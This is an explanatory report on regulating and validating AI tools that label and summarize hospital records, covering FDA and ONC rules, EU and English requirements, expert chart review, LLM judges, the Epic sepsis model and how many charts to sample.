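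**A radiology summary with a recommended diagnosis.** One of the FDA's examples matches this tool almost exactly. The software drafts a report summary from a radiologist's findings, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, and the professional should review, revise and finalize it. The FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion for this software. If the software also analyzes the image to produce the findings or take measurements, it becomes a device that the FDA intends to oversee. It also becomes one if it bases the diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. This could be a problem for a language model that draws on its general training instead of a named guideline.

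The rule on urgency applies even to tools whose input is text. The FDA also describes software that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to decide whether the patient should get a particular drug. That software is a device, although it never processes the scan.

### Model cards under HTI-1

Suppliers of record software have also had to disclose how their predictive tools work, whether or not those tools were medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification program for this software. Certification is voluntary for suppliers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs.

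Since January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. Together they amount to a model card, a standard disclosure of a model's purpose, training data, testing, performance and known limits. They also identify the tool's developer and funder and describe how the developer will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that they cover uses the developer considers out of scope and any use of demographic or social data.

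HTI-1 defines a predictive tool broadly, as technology that derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* concludes that large language models would probably count as predictive tools if a developer of certified software supplied them to support decisions. So an infection label from the record vendor would probably need a card.

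The cards had gaps even before ONC decided to remove them. A vendor had to provide them only for tools it supplied as part of its own certified product. According to Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), this excluded another company's tool even if it used data from the certified software or sent its output through that software. Most hospitals that use generative AI have tools from these third parties. Under the regulation text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), some entries could also be blank, including results from testing on outside data, as long as the software indicated that the information was not available. Access to the cards could be limited to a set of identified users.

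### HTI-5 and the end of the requirement

ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. It removes 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises seven, including the one on decision support. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC deleted the paragraphs that required source attributes (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)(iv) and (v)) and the one on managing the risks of predictive tools (vi). ONC also ended developers' duty to keep both up to date (170.402(b)(4)).

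The deletion takes effect on December 28, 2026. A few other parts of the rule start on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional audit office. Until December 28, certified products must provide the cards, so hospitals should save copies for every predictive tool they run as a record of what the supplier claimed about it.

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. At the proposal stage, it had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The health department estimates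 that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion across all its provisions.

ONC had proposed removing 34 criteria and later dropped many of its plans. It still removed the model card requirement, although it acknowledged the value of transparency and a large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed the change. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy, approve and check tools, rather than clinicians at the bedside.

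The commenters have the stronger argument on who reads the cards. A committee deciding whether to buy the infection label needs a description of training data, even if a doctor on a night shift has little use for one. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence of the cards' value. ONC's point about cost is harder to judge, because the savings estimate does not show how much investment the cards discouraged.

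ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in the record fall outside FDA device review, so the nondiscrimination rule is their only remaining federal minimum. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The model card was a convenient place for hospitals to look for that information.

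Suppliers still have one federal reason to disclose how their tools work. To stay outside device regulation, a supplier has to let clinicians review the basis for its tool's recommendations, and the FDA suggests doing this by describing the tool's purpose, data and validation. This reason does not apply to tools that make no clinical recommendation, such as one that lists infections only to count them.

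### What to put in the contract

From December 28, a hospital that wants this information from a supplier will generally have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a term of the purchase agreement and requiring them again at each model update. For the infection label, the contract could require the supplier to provide:

- the intended use and patients, known limits, and any uses it advises against;
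- the tool's developer and funder, and the name and version of the underlying model;
- a description of the training and test data, including the types of operation and hospital;
- sensitivity, specificity and PPV, with the infection rate in the test group;
- any use of race, sex, age or similar traits;
- its plan for managing risks, monitoring performance and updating the model.

A supplier that built its product on another company's model may be unable to describe the training data. If so, the contract should state this, and the hospital will have to rely more on its own tests.

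HTI-5 also ends the federal requirement for developers to manage the risks of these tools after deployment. Unless the contract assigns monitoring to the supplier, the hospital may be the only one doing it. Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record which outputs staff override and how long each review takes. It cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review. Measuring how often reviewers disagreed with the software required a record of both decisions.

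### Voluntary certification

Some private organizations now offer outside reviews of how hospitals manage AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, introduced a voluntary certification in June 2026. It had published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group. The guidance covers governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. CHAI's playbooks are meant to help hospitals apply the guidance. CHAI also publishes a model card template that a hospital could attach to a contract.

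The Joint Commission certifies an organization's governance, not individual products. A certificate can show that a hospital has a process for approving tools and following up on problems, but not how many infections a particular label misses. A supplier therefore cannot use a customer's certificate as evidence that its product works.

URAC, another accreditation body, has separate tracks for organizations that develop health AI and those that use it. The developer track could help a buyer judge whether a supplier has sound procedures, though the buyer would still need results from its own patients. Neither program replaces FDA authorization or satisfies state laws on reviewing AI output.

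### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment, which excludes software that only stores or transmits records. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exclusion for recommendations that a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor called a notified body must examine it before sale.

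The infection flag for surgeons would probably fall into this group, even if a surgeon checks every case. A list used only for counting infections might not be a device. A note summary is harder to classify, because it does more than store text but may not be intended to guide treatment. Hospitals can build devices for their own use under lighter rules if they meet quality management conditions and no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs.

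The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Hospitals will have to follow the supplier's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage. The delay does not affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

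### England

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, and they apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the supplier and DCB0160 covers the organization that deploys the product. The supplier and the deploying organization must each appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log and write a safety case.

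For the infection label, one entry in the log might be "model misses an infection and the surgeon does not examine the wound". The hospital would record the possible causes, how likely and how serious the harm is, what it has done to reduce the risk and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital can start from the supplier's safety case but can't adopt it unchanged, because the hazard depends on how local staff use the label. If surgeons examine every wound anyway, a missed flag matters less than it would in a clinic that calls back only flagged patients.

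Medical device law applies separately. NHS England issued guidance in 2025 on ambient scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits. It says that a product that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarize the speech probably is. An English hospital may therefore need to check a note summary more carefully than an American hospital would.

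### Who must do what before release

A hospital that builds its own tool takes on many of the supplier's tasks as well as its own.

| Situation | Supplier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| US, software that meets all four criteria | Gives clinicians the means to review the basis for each recommendation | Should record why the tool qualifies and keep its use within those limits |
| US, software under FDA enforcement discretion | Keeps the product within the conditions in the FDA's guidance | Should record that it relies on FDA policy and check for new guidance |
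| US, software that the FDA oversees as a device | Obtains any FDA clearance or approval the device needs | Should confirm that the authorization covers the planned use |
| US, predictive tool in certified record software, before December 28, 2026 | Provides the source attributes and manages risks | Should read the model card and save a copy |
| US, the same tool from December 28, 2026 | Has no certification duty to provide a card; contract terms apply | Should obtain the information by contract and arrange monitoring; must still follow the nondiscrimination rule |
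| EU, medical device | Completes the required assessment and applies the CE mark; meets AI Act duties from August 2028 if the device is high-risk | Checks the CE mark and intended purpose; prepares for oversight, monitoring and log-keeping under the AI Act |
| England, health software | Completes the DCB0129 safety case and meets device law where it applies | Appoints a clinical safety officer and completes the DCB0160 safety case |

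## Checking the output against expert chart review

To measure a label's errors, a hospital needs correct answers, which experts have to supply by reading charts. Researchers call the best available set of answers the reference standard. If the reference standard is wrong, the sensitivity and PPV calculated from it will be wrong too.

### Building the reference standard

The check starts with a written definition of infection. Reading the invented surgeon's note, one reviewer may count the cloudy drainage as pus while another doesn't, and a third may treat the antibiotic as proof of infection. The definition has to settle these points in advance, along with how many days after the operation an infection still counts.

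The rule for what counts as a match also has to cover blanks. *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, a breast cancer study, counted a value as a match if the model and the human reviewer both left it blank, and as a mismatch if only one did. That is reasonable, but a field that is empty in most charts will then get a high match rate even if the model often misreads the recorded values.

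The hospital then decides what reviewers may see. If they read only the notes that the model received, the test measures how well the model reads. If they read the whole chart, including laboratory results and scans, the test also counts infections that the model missed because the record pipeline left something out. The whole chart is the better basis for deciding whether to use a tool, while the narrower test helps to locate a fault. The definition should also specify whose opinion counts. *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025) describes the rule at Flatiron Health, a US company that extracts cancer data from medical records. Flatiron accepts that a cancer has progressed only if a clinician who treats the patient confirms it, so a report from a radiologist who has never seen the patient is not enough.

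Reviewers need training in the definition. Flatiron's abstractors are current or former nurses and tumor registrars, and they follow guidelines that the company's clinicians have revised for about a decade. A hospital can train its reviewers on a small scale by having them label the same 20 or 30 practice charts, compare answers and rewrite any unclear rules before the real review begins.

Two people should then review each chart without seeing each other's answers. This is expensive, and many studies limit it. In the breast cancer study, five oncologists labeled 366 patients, but a senior oncologist rechecked only 37 of them. Even trained reviewers disagree. *Assessing the reliability accuracy and utility of clinical abstraction methods*, from the data company Tempus, found that at least one abstractor agreed with an oncologist on 85% to 100% of answers for variables with fixed categories.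 For dates, the range was 80% to 100%, even when answers up to 30 days apart counted as agreement.

### Measuring agreement

Simple percentages can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 charts:

| | B: infected | B: not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: infected | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A: not infected | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

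They agree on 92 charts, but they would agree on most of them by luck. If each reviewer picked 12% of charts at random and called them infected, both would say yes on about 1% of charts and no on about 77%, so they would agree on roughly 79%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the reviewers got from that level toward perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.62

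A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each reviewer had called half the charts infected, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. The lower figure reflects a real problem, because the reviewers agreed on only half of the 16 charts that at least one of them called infected.

Some studies report Gwet's AC1 instead, which estimates chance agreement differently. For these 100 charts, AC1 is 0.90, so a reader can't compare an AC1 from one study with a kappa from another.

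A third reviewer, usually a more senior one, then decides the eight disputed charts, a step called adjudication. The hospital should note the reason for each decision and keep the original answers, which show how much experts differ on the task. If most of the disputes concern cloudy drainage, the definition needs another sentence and the reviewers need to recheck the charts it affects. Some charts may not contain enough information for anyone to decide, and the hospital can report results with and without them.

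### Blind review and fresh test charts

Reviewers should record their own answers before they see the model's. Someone who has just read "infection: no" and a fluent explanation may not look as hard for the sentence in the chart that contradicts it. The model's errors then get into the reference standard, and the model's score goes up. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, uses ten criteria for study quality, including blinding of assessors and independence of the reference standard.

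This rule applies to testing, and everyday abstraction can work differently. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found that having people check a model's answers was more accurate than fully manual review. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a model captured 41 survival events in breast cancer records and manual review captured 11, possibly because reviewers overlooked scattered information about deaths. A test that used such manual review as the reference standard would count some of the model's correct findings as errors.

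If reviewers reopen only the charts on which the model and the reference standard disagree, the model's score can rise but not fall, because mistakes that the model and the reviewers share stay hidden. A fairer second review would include a random sample of the charts on which the two agreed, and would hide from reviewers which answer came from the model.

Test charts also have to be separate from the charts used to write the prompt. Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, describe a project by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the US Department of Veterans Affairs to find substance use diagnoses in 919,783 notes. The team tried several prompts on a small set of expert-labeled notes, revised the wording to address recurring errors, and used the best prompt on the full collection. That is a sensible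 way to choose a prompt, but the best prompt's score on the notes used to choose it is partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts would each label 80% of new charts correctly. On a set of 50 charts, chance alone could put the best score near 90%, or somewhat lower if the prompts tend to fail on the same charts.

The hospital should divide its charts by patient rather than by note. Clinicians copy so much text from one note to the next that a note the prompt writers haven't seen may repeat passages they have already studied. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the test results, it needs fresh charts for the next test.

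### Flatiron's VALID framework

Flatiron has turned these principles into a published procedure called VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data). The company, an affiliate of the drug maker Roche, has a commercial interest in the results because its customers have to trust data extracted by models before they will pay for it. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides the framework into three parts: accuracy for each variable, automated checks, and replication of known results.

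Errors in the reference standard can lower a model's score even when its output is correct. In *From the EHR to Digital Twins*, Cohen gives the example of a student who answers all ten questions on a test correctly but scores only seven because the answer key has three mistakes. Flatiron therefore has one abstractor create the reference standard, then scores both the model and a second abstractor against it. The difference between the two scores shows how far the model falls short of a trained person on the same charts.

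The usual score is F1, which combines precision (another name for PPV) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The infection label in the 10,000-operation example has a precision of 38% and a recall of 90%, so its F1 is 0.53.

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside a human's, because a sensitivity of 80% could be poor for one task and as good as experts manage for another. But a small gap between the two scores can mean that both did badly. Mistakes in the reference standard also shrink the gap. If 10% of its yes-or-no answers are wrong at random, a true difference of 10 percentage points in accuracy will be measured as 8. A hospital should ask a supplier for both scores as well as the difference.

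### When accurate variables make a bad dataset

A dataset can score well on every variable and still be unusable. Cohen (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, explains that dates only a few days off can put events in the wrong order. Suppose a patient's wound infection began on March 9 and the surgeon started an antibiotic on March 10. If the model dates the infection to March 12, the antibiotic seems to come first, and a researcher might mistake it for a preventive drug that failed. A test that accepts dates within 30 days of the true one would still count March 12 as correct.

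Small errors also accumulate. If a study needs five variables, each correct for 95% of patients, and the errors are independent, only 77% of patients will have all five right. Averages can hide problems too. Cohen points out that a model may extract oral drugs accurately as a group but do worse on the one drug a study is about.

The second part of VALID uses software to search for contradictions and implausible values. For the infection label, it could look for infections dated before the operation, or for an infection rate after hernia repair that is far higher than the rate after bowel surgery. These checks are practical to run on every record, but they cannot catch a wrong answer that looks normal. Mahbub and colleagues used phrase rules and a check that the source note supported each answer, and removed 14.59% of the diagnoses their model had extracted. Their rules rejected any extracted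 phrase containing words such as "history", "denies" or "rule out". Such rules can also discard true diagnoses, but the team considered a false diagnosis in the data worse than a missed one.

In the third part, Flatiron uses the dataset to repeat an analysis with a known result, such as how long patients survive on a particular treatment. A hospital could compare a year of infection labels with its infection prevention staff's manual counts for the same operations.

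### Results in cancer data

Flatiron Health (2025) tested a Claude model from Anthropic on cancer progression, meaning growth or spread of the disease, across 14 types of cancer. Progression is hard to identify because doctors may describe it in vague or contradictory terms, or not at all. The model's F1 scores were similar to those of expert abstractors, and its data gave nearly identical estimates of progression-free survival, the time patients live before their cancer gets worse. Flatiron Health's *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (2025) says more cautiously that the model "approached" expert performance. Neither document gives the F1 scores, so the size of the gap is unclear.

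The model did worse than Flatiron wanted on endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. Borfitz reports that it confused tests from the initial diagnosis of advanced disease with signs of later progression. Human abstractors tended to struggle with the same cases. A separate Flatiron study of breast cancer diagnoses found that recall was higher for Black patients than for White patients, and lower for patients aged 75 and over. Some older patients may spend the winter in another state and see a different doctor there, which would leave gaps in their charts that changing the prompt could not fix.

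In 2026, Flatiron applied all three parts of VALID to prostate cancer. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer...* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the US results, and *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model...* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK results. In the table, "resistant" cancer grows despite treatment to lower testosterone, and "hormone-pathway drugs" block the effect of testosterone on the cancer.

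| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the model's dataset | 373,524 | 13,901 |
| Patients in each test set | 349 to 500 | 587 |
| F1 gap between model and abstractor, first diagnosis | 2.10 points | Within 2.6 points |
| F1 gap, diagnosis of spread | 2.11 points | Within 2.3 points |
| F1 gap, resistant or not | 0.52 points | Not reported |
| Median survival with hormone-pathway drugs, model vs. human data | 25.3 vs. 24.4 months | 44.8 vs. 42.3 months |
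| Median survival with a second drug type, model vs. human data | 15.8 vs. 15.9 months (PARP inhibitors) | 37.1 vs. 37.0 months (taxanes) |

The US and UK survival figures are not comparable because the two studies selected patients differently and the UK study counted survival from the diagnosis of spread. The diagnosis scores in both studies covered dates, and the UK study counted a date as correct if it was within 30 days.

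The plausibility checks were also reassuring. In the UK data, only 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had their prostate removed, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later. That fits normal practice, since surgeons rarely remove the prostate once the cancer has spread. In the US data, the share of patients who received more than one line of treatment before their cancer became resistant was 3.3 percentage points higher than in the human-abstracted data.

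In *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research*, a Flatiron article that refers to the company's "biopharma partners", Hankinson (2026) calls the US survival results "clinically interchangeable". That is fair when describing how patients fare overall. It is less certain when comparing two drugs, where a difference of 0.9 months could matter if the model made more errors for one drug than for the other. Matching medians also don't prove that individual records are right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

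The UK comparison with the national cancer registry is stronger evidence, because Flatiron's abstractors did not produce the registry. One-year survival for stage IV cancer was 85.4% in the model's data and 84.3% in the registry. The share of patients whose cancer had spread by diagnosis was 18.6% in the model's data and 16.4% in the registry. Some of the difference may come from which hospitals supplied Flatiron's data.

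All of these results come from Flatiron's own staff and records. They show that a company with trained abstractors and years of written rules can get close to human accuracy with a model, but a hospital using a quickly written prompt should not expect the same accuracy.

### Checking free text

To check a summary, reviewers have to split it into separate facts and compare each one with the chart. Suppose a model summarizes the surgeon's note as "On day 9, the surgeon opened a wound abscess and started a seven-day course of cephalexin." The chart includes the visit on day 9, the opening of the wound and the cephalexin, but not the abscess or the seven-day duration. Those two details are unsupported claims, which are statements that the patient's record does not support or that it contradicts.

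Counting unsupported claims doesn't reveal what the summary left out, such as the recheck on Friday. Before reading the model's summary, reviewers can list the facts that a good summary must contain, then check which are missing. They also need to grade the severity of each error, because leaving out the recheck could harm the patient, while writing "abscess" may not change the treatment.

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) offers a scheme for checking output. It covers invented or incorrect statements, omissions, and statements that overstate or understate how serious or certain a finding is. Reviewers then give the whole text one of four risk levels. Expert review is unnecessary at level 1 and optional at level 2. An expert must review the text at level 3 and rewrite it at level 4.

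### Using a second model as the judge

Checking every fact by hand takes so long that many researchers now use a second language model to do it. Aali and colleagues developed MedVAL, a method for training models to evaluate medical text, and tested it on 840 outputs graded by 12 physicians. The tasks included summarizing radiology reports and translating hospital notes into Spanish. To get a mix of good and bad texts, the team instructed the models that wrote them to include errors of varying severity.

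Before MedVAL training, GPT-4o caught 83.5% of the unsafe texts and passed 86.1% of the safe ones. Afterwards it caught 79.2% and passed 90.6%, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Small models changed much more. Llama-3.2-3B caught 8.6% of unsafe texts before training and 91.9% after, but the share of safe texts it passed fell from 96% to 56%. On 90 texts that several physicians had graded, GPT-4o did about as well as a single physician, within a margin of five points. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and a current one may do better.

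Suppose 50 of every 1,000 summaries are unsafe. At these rates, the trained GPT-4o judge would flag about 129 summaries, including 40 of the unsafe ones, and pass the other 10. Staff who read only the flagged summaries would have far less to read, but the hospital would need another safeguard against the 10 unsafe ones that passed.

In other studies, agreement between model judges and experts varied. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. Simple agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%, in the 13 studies that reported it. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten that reported it. Judges generally did better on narrow questions with explicit criteria. One judge that checked summaries of hospital stays statement by statement agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements, while another that rated mental health counseling reached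 73% agreement.

The result can depend heavily on how researchers define agreement. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another, agreement was 80% but kappa was only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. Small changes to the material can also change the result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking original medical concepts and 0.24 when checking versions that researchers had altered.

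Li and colleagues also describe how judges fail. They may reward fluent or confident writing that is wrong, and they sometimes report flaws that don't exist. A judge from the same model family as the tool may share its gaps in knowledge and approve its mistakes. In studies of diagnosis codes, judges mishandled conditions from the patient's past. The Stanford infection tool made a similar error when it flagged patients whose surgery was meant to treat an existing infection, so a second model might well have approved some of those false alarms.

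Most of this evidence concerns generated text. Only two of the 134 studies used a judge to check the extraction of structured data, which is the closest match to an infection label. In a further example, Mahbub and colleagues used a larger model to check substance use diagnoses that the first model had found in the notes but that had no matching diagnosis code. The judge's decisions agreed well with an expert's (AC1 0.80), though the kappa could be much lower on a task with unbalanced answers. The team also found that the extracted diagnoses were better than the structured data at predicting which patients would later enter specialist treatment, which supports the diagnoses without relying on the judge.

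The evidence supports a hospital using a judge to sort cases, with people reading those it flags or marks as uncertain, but not using it in place of the reference standard. Experts still have to label a local sample to measure how often the judge is wrong, and do so again when the model, the prompt or the type of note changes. They also need to read some of what the judge approves. If a judge checks only the 474 charts that the infection label flagged, it can remove false alarms but cannot find the 20 infections that the label missed. Finding those requires someone to read unflagged charts, which may take a long time because only about one in 500 contains an infection.

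## How many records to check, and what it costs

Chart review is expensive, so a hospital will want to know whether it can rely on another institution's results instead. If it can't, it has to decide how many charts to read.

### Why results from elsewhere may not apply

PPV depends on the infection rate. The infection label's PPV is 38% where 2% of patients have infections. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 61% at a hospital where the rate is 5%, and 23% where it is 1%. A hospital that knows its own infection rate can correct the PPV without reading any charts.

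The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that they often won't, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. A language model takes its measurements from the notes, so differences in how notes are written can affect its accuracy. Suppose one hospital's discharge template ends every letter with "Call us if you notice redness, pus or fever." A label that was accurate on notes without that sentence might flag healthy patients there.

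Direct evidence on note style is limited. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, generated artificial notes from the records of children with suspected appendicitis at German hospitals, then shuffled the sentences. Language models that made the diagnosis themselves became markedly less accurate, although the facts were the same. A system that used a language model only to extract the facts, and a conventional statistical model to make the diagnosis, lost less accuracy. Real hospitals' notes differ in other ways too, so the experiment shows that sentence order can affect accuracy, but not how much accuracy a tool would lose if it moved to another hospital.

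A model's performance can also depend on language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) put the same medical questions to six models in English and Hausa, and scored the answers from −1 (harmful) to 2 (correct). Five small models that can run on local computers averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading commercial model fell less, from 2.00 to 1.75. The study covers only 128 answers, none of which involved reading a chart. Still, a hospital that replaces a commercial model with a small local one should not assume that its earlier test results still apply, especially if its notes aren't in English.

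*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* found that a model for finding errors in radiology reports performed consistently across several centers, possibly because radiology reports are more uniform than surgical notes. Miranti and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Stanford infection tool would catch every infection elsewhere with the same prompt.

A case from Duke shows how far a model's results can shift even when it doesn't use free text. RECUR is a statistical model that detects the return of breast cancer from structured data, such as diagnosis and procedure codes. In its original external validation, a test on patients outside the data used to build it, RECUR had a sensitivity of 74.7% and a PPV of 86.8%. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, applied it at Duke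 with the same cutoff. For cancers that returned within three years, sensitivity was 63% and PPV was 50%. The share of cancer-free patients whom RECUR wrongly flagged rose from 0.9% to 2.8%, so a lower recurrence rate can't explain the whole drop in PPV. Some of the difference may arise because the original study tracked patients for varying lengths of time.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, the record vendor Epic Systems released a conventional statistical model, not a language model, that scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

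In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Its PPV was 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

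The gap comes partly from how the two analyses defined and timed sepsis, not only from the move to a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal one and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition. A hospital that compares its results with a supplier's should therefore compare the reference standards first.

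Later studies found that performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 47% to 83% in external validations of the first version. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals that found worse performance where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

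Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The second version outperformed the first at every site, with AUCs from 82% to 92%. But the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

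PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 13% to 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 92%, but a PPV of only 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 85% and a PPV of 26%, and sepsis was more than three times as common there. Local routines also mattered. The model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases but only 10% of Emory's.

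A sepsis model predicts an event from vital signs and laboratory results, while the infection label is based on what clinicians have already written. The size of the sepsis model's errors is therefore a poor guide to the size of the label's errors, but both depend on local patients and on how local staff record care.

### The number of charts needed

To measure sensitivity, reviewers need true cases, because uninfected patients reveal nothing about missed infections. The usual formula for the number of cases is:

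cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 of 100 repetitions would produce a range containing the true value. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 139 infections.

If reviewers pick charts at random and 2% of patients have infections, they need to read about 6,950 charts to find 139. At an assumed 15 minutes per chart, that takes about 1,740 hours, close to a year of full-time work for one person. A margin of 10 points requires only 35 infections, so reviewers would need to read 1,750 charts, which takes about 440 hours.

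These figures assume that the hospital has enough patients. A hospital that performs 1,000 operations a year sees about 20 infections and would need seven years to collect 139. If its staff read every chart from one year and found that the label had caught 18 of 20 infections, they would know the label's exact sensitivity for that year. But the result would be compatible with a sensitivity of anywhere from 68% to 99% in future years.

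### Reading the flagged charts and a sample of the rest

A common shortcut is stratified sampling, in which reviewers divide the charts into groups and sample each group at a different rate. For the infection label, they could read all 474 flagged charts and a random 1,000 of the 9,526 unflagged ones. Reading these 1,474 charts would take about 370 hours.

On average, reviewers would confirm 180 infections among the flagged charts and find two among the unflagged ones. Each unflagged chart they read stands for about 9.5 unflagged patients, so they have to scale up the missed cases:

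estimated missed infections = 2 × 9,526 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 19

estimated sensitivity = 180 ÷ (180 + 19) ≈ 90%

A team that skips this step and counts only the charts it read would get 180 out of 182, a sensitivity of 99%. It would calculate a specificity of 77% instead of 97%, because the sample includes all the false alarms but leaves out most of the correctly unflagged patients. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, this mistake overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38.

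Even when calculated correctly, the sensitivity estimate depends on just two charts. Finding two infections in 1,000 charts is compatible with about 2 to 69 missed infections among all the unflagged patients, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 72% to 99%. There is also about a one-in-nine chance that the sample would contain no missed infections, and the hospital would then estimate a sensitivity of 100%.

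The saving is mostly in measuring PPV, which reviewers know exactly for that year's patients because they read every flagged chart. Picking 1,474 charts entirely at random would measure sensitivity about as well, because that sample would also contain only about three missed infections.

| Design | Charts | Hours at 15 minutes each | Plausible range for sensitivity | Plausible range for PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
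| Random charts | 6,950 | 1,740 | 85% to 95% | 33% to 43% |
| Random charts | 1,474 | 370 | 73% to 98% | 28% to 50% |
| All flagged charts plus 1,000 unflagged | 1,474 | 370 | 72% to 99% | Exactly 38% for that year |

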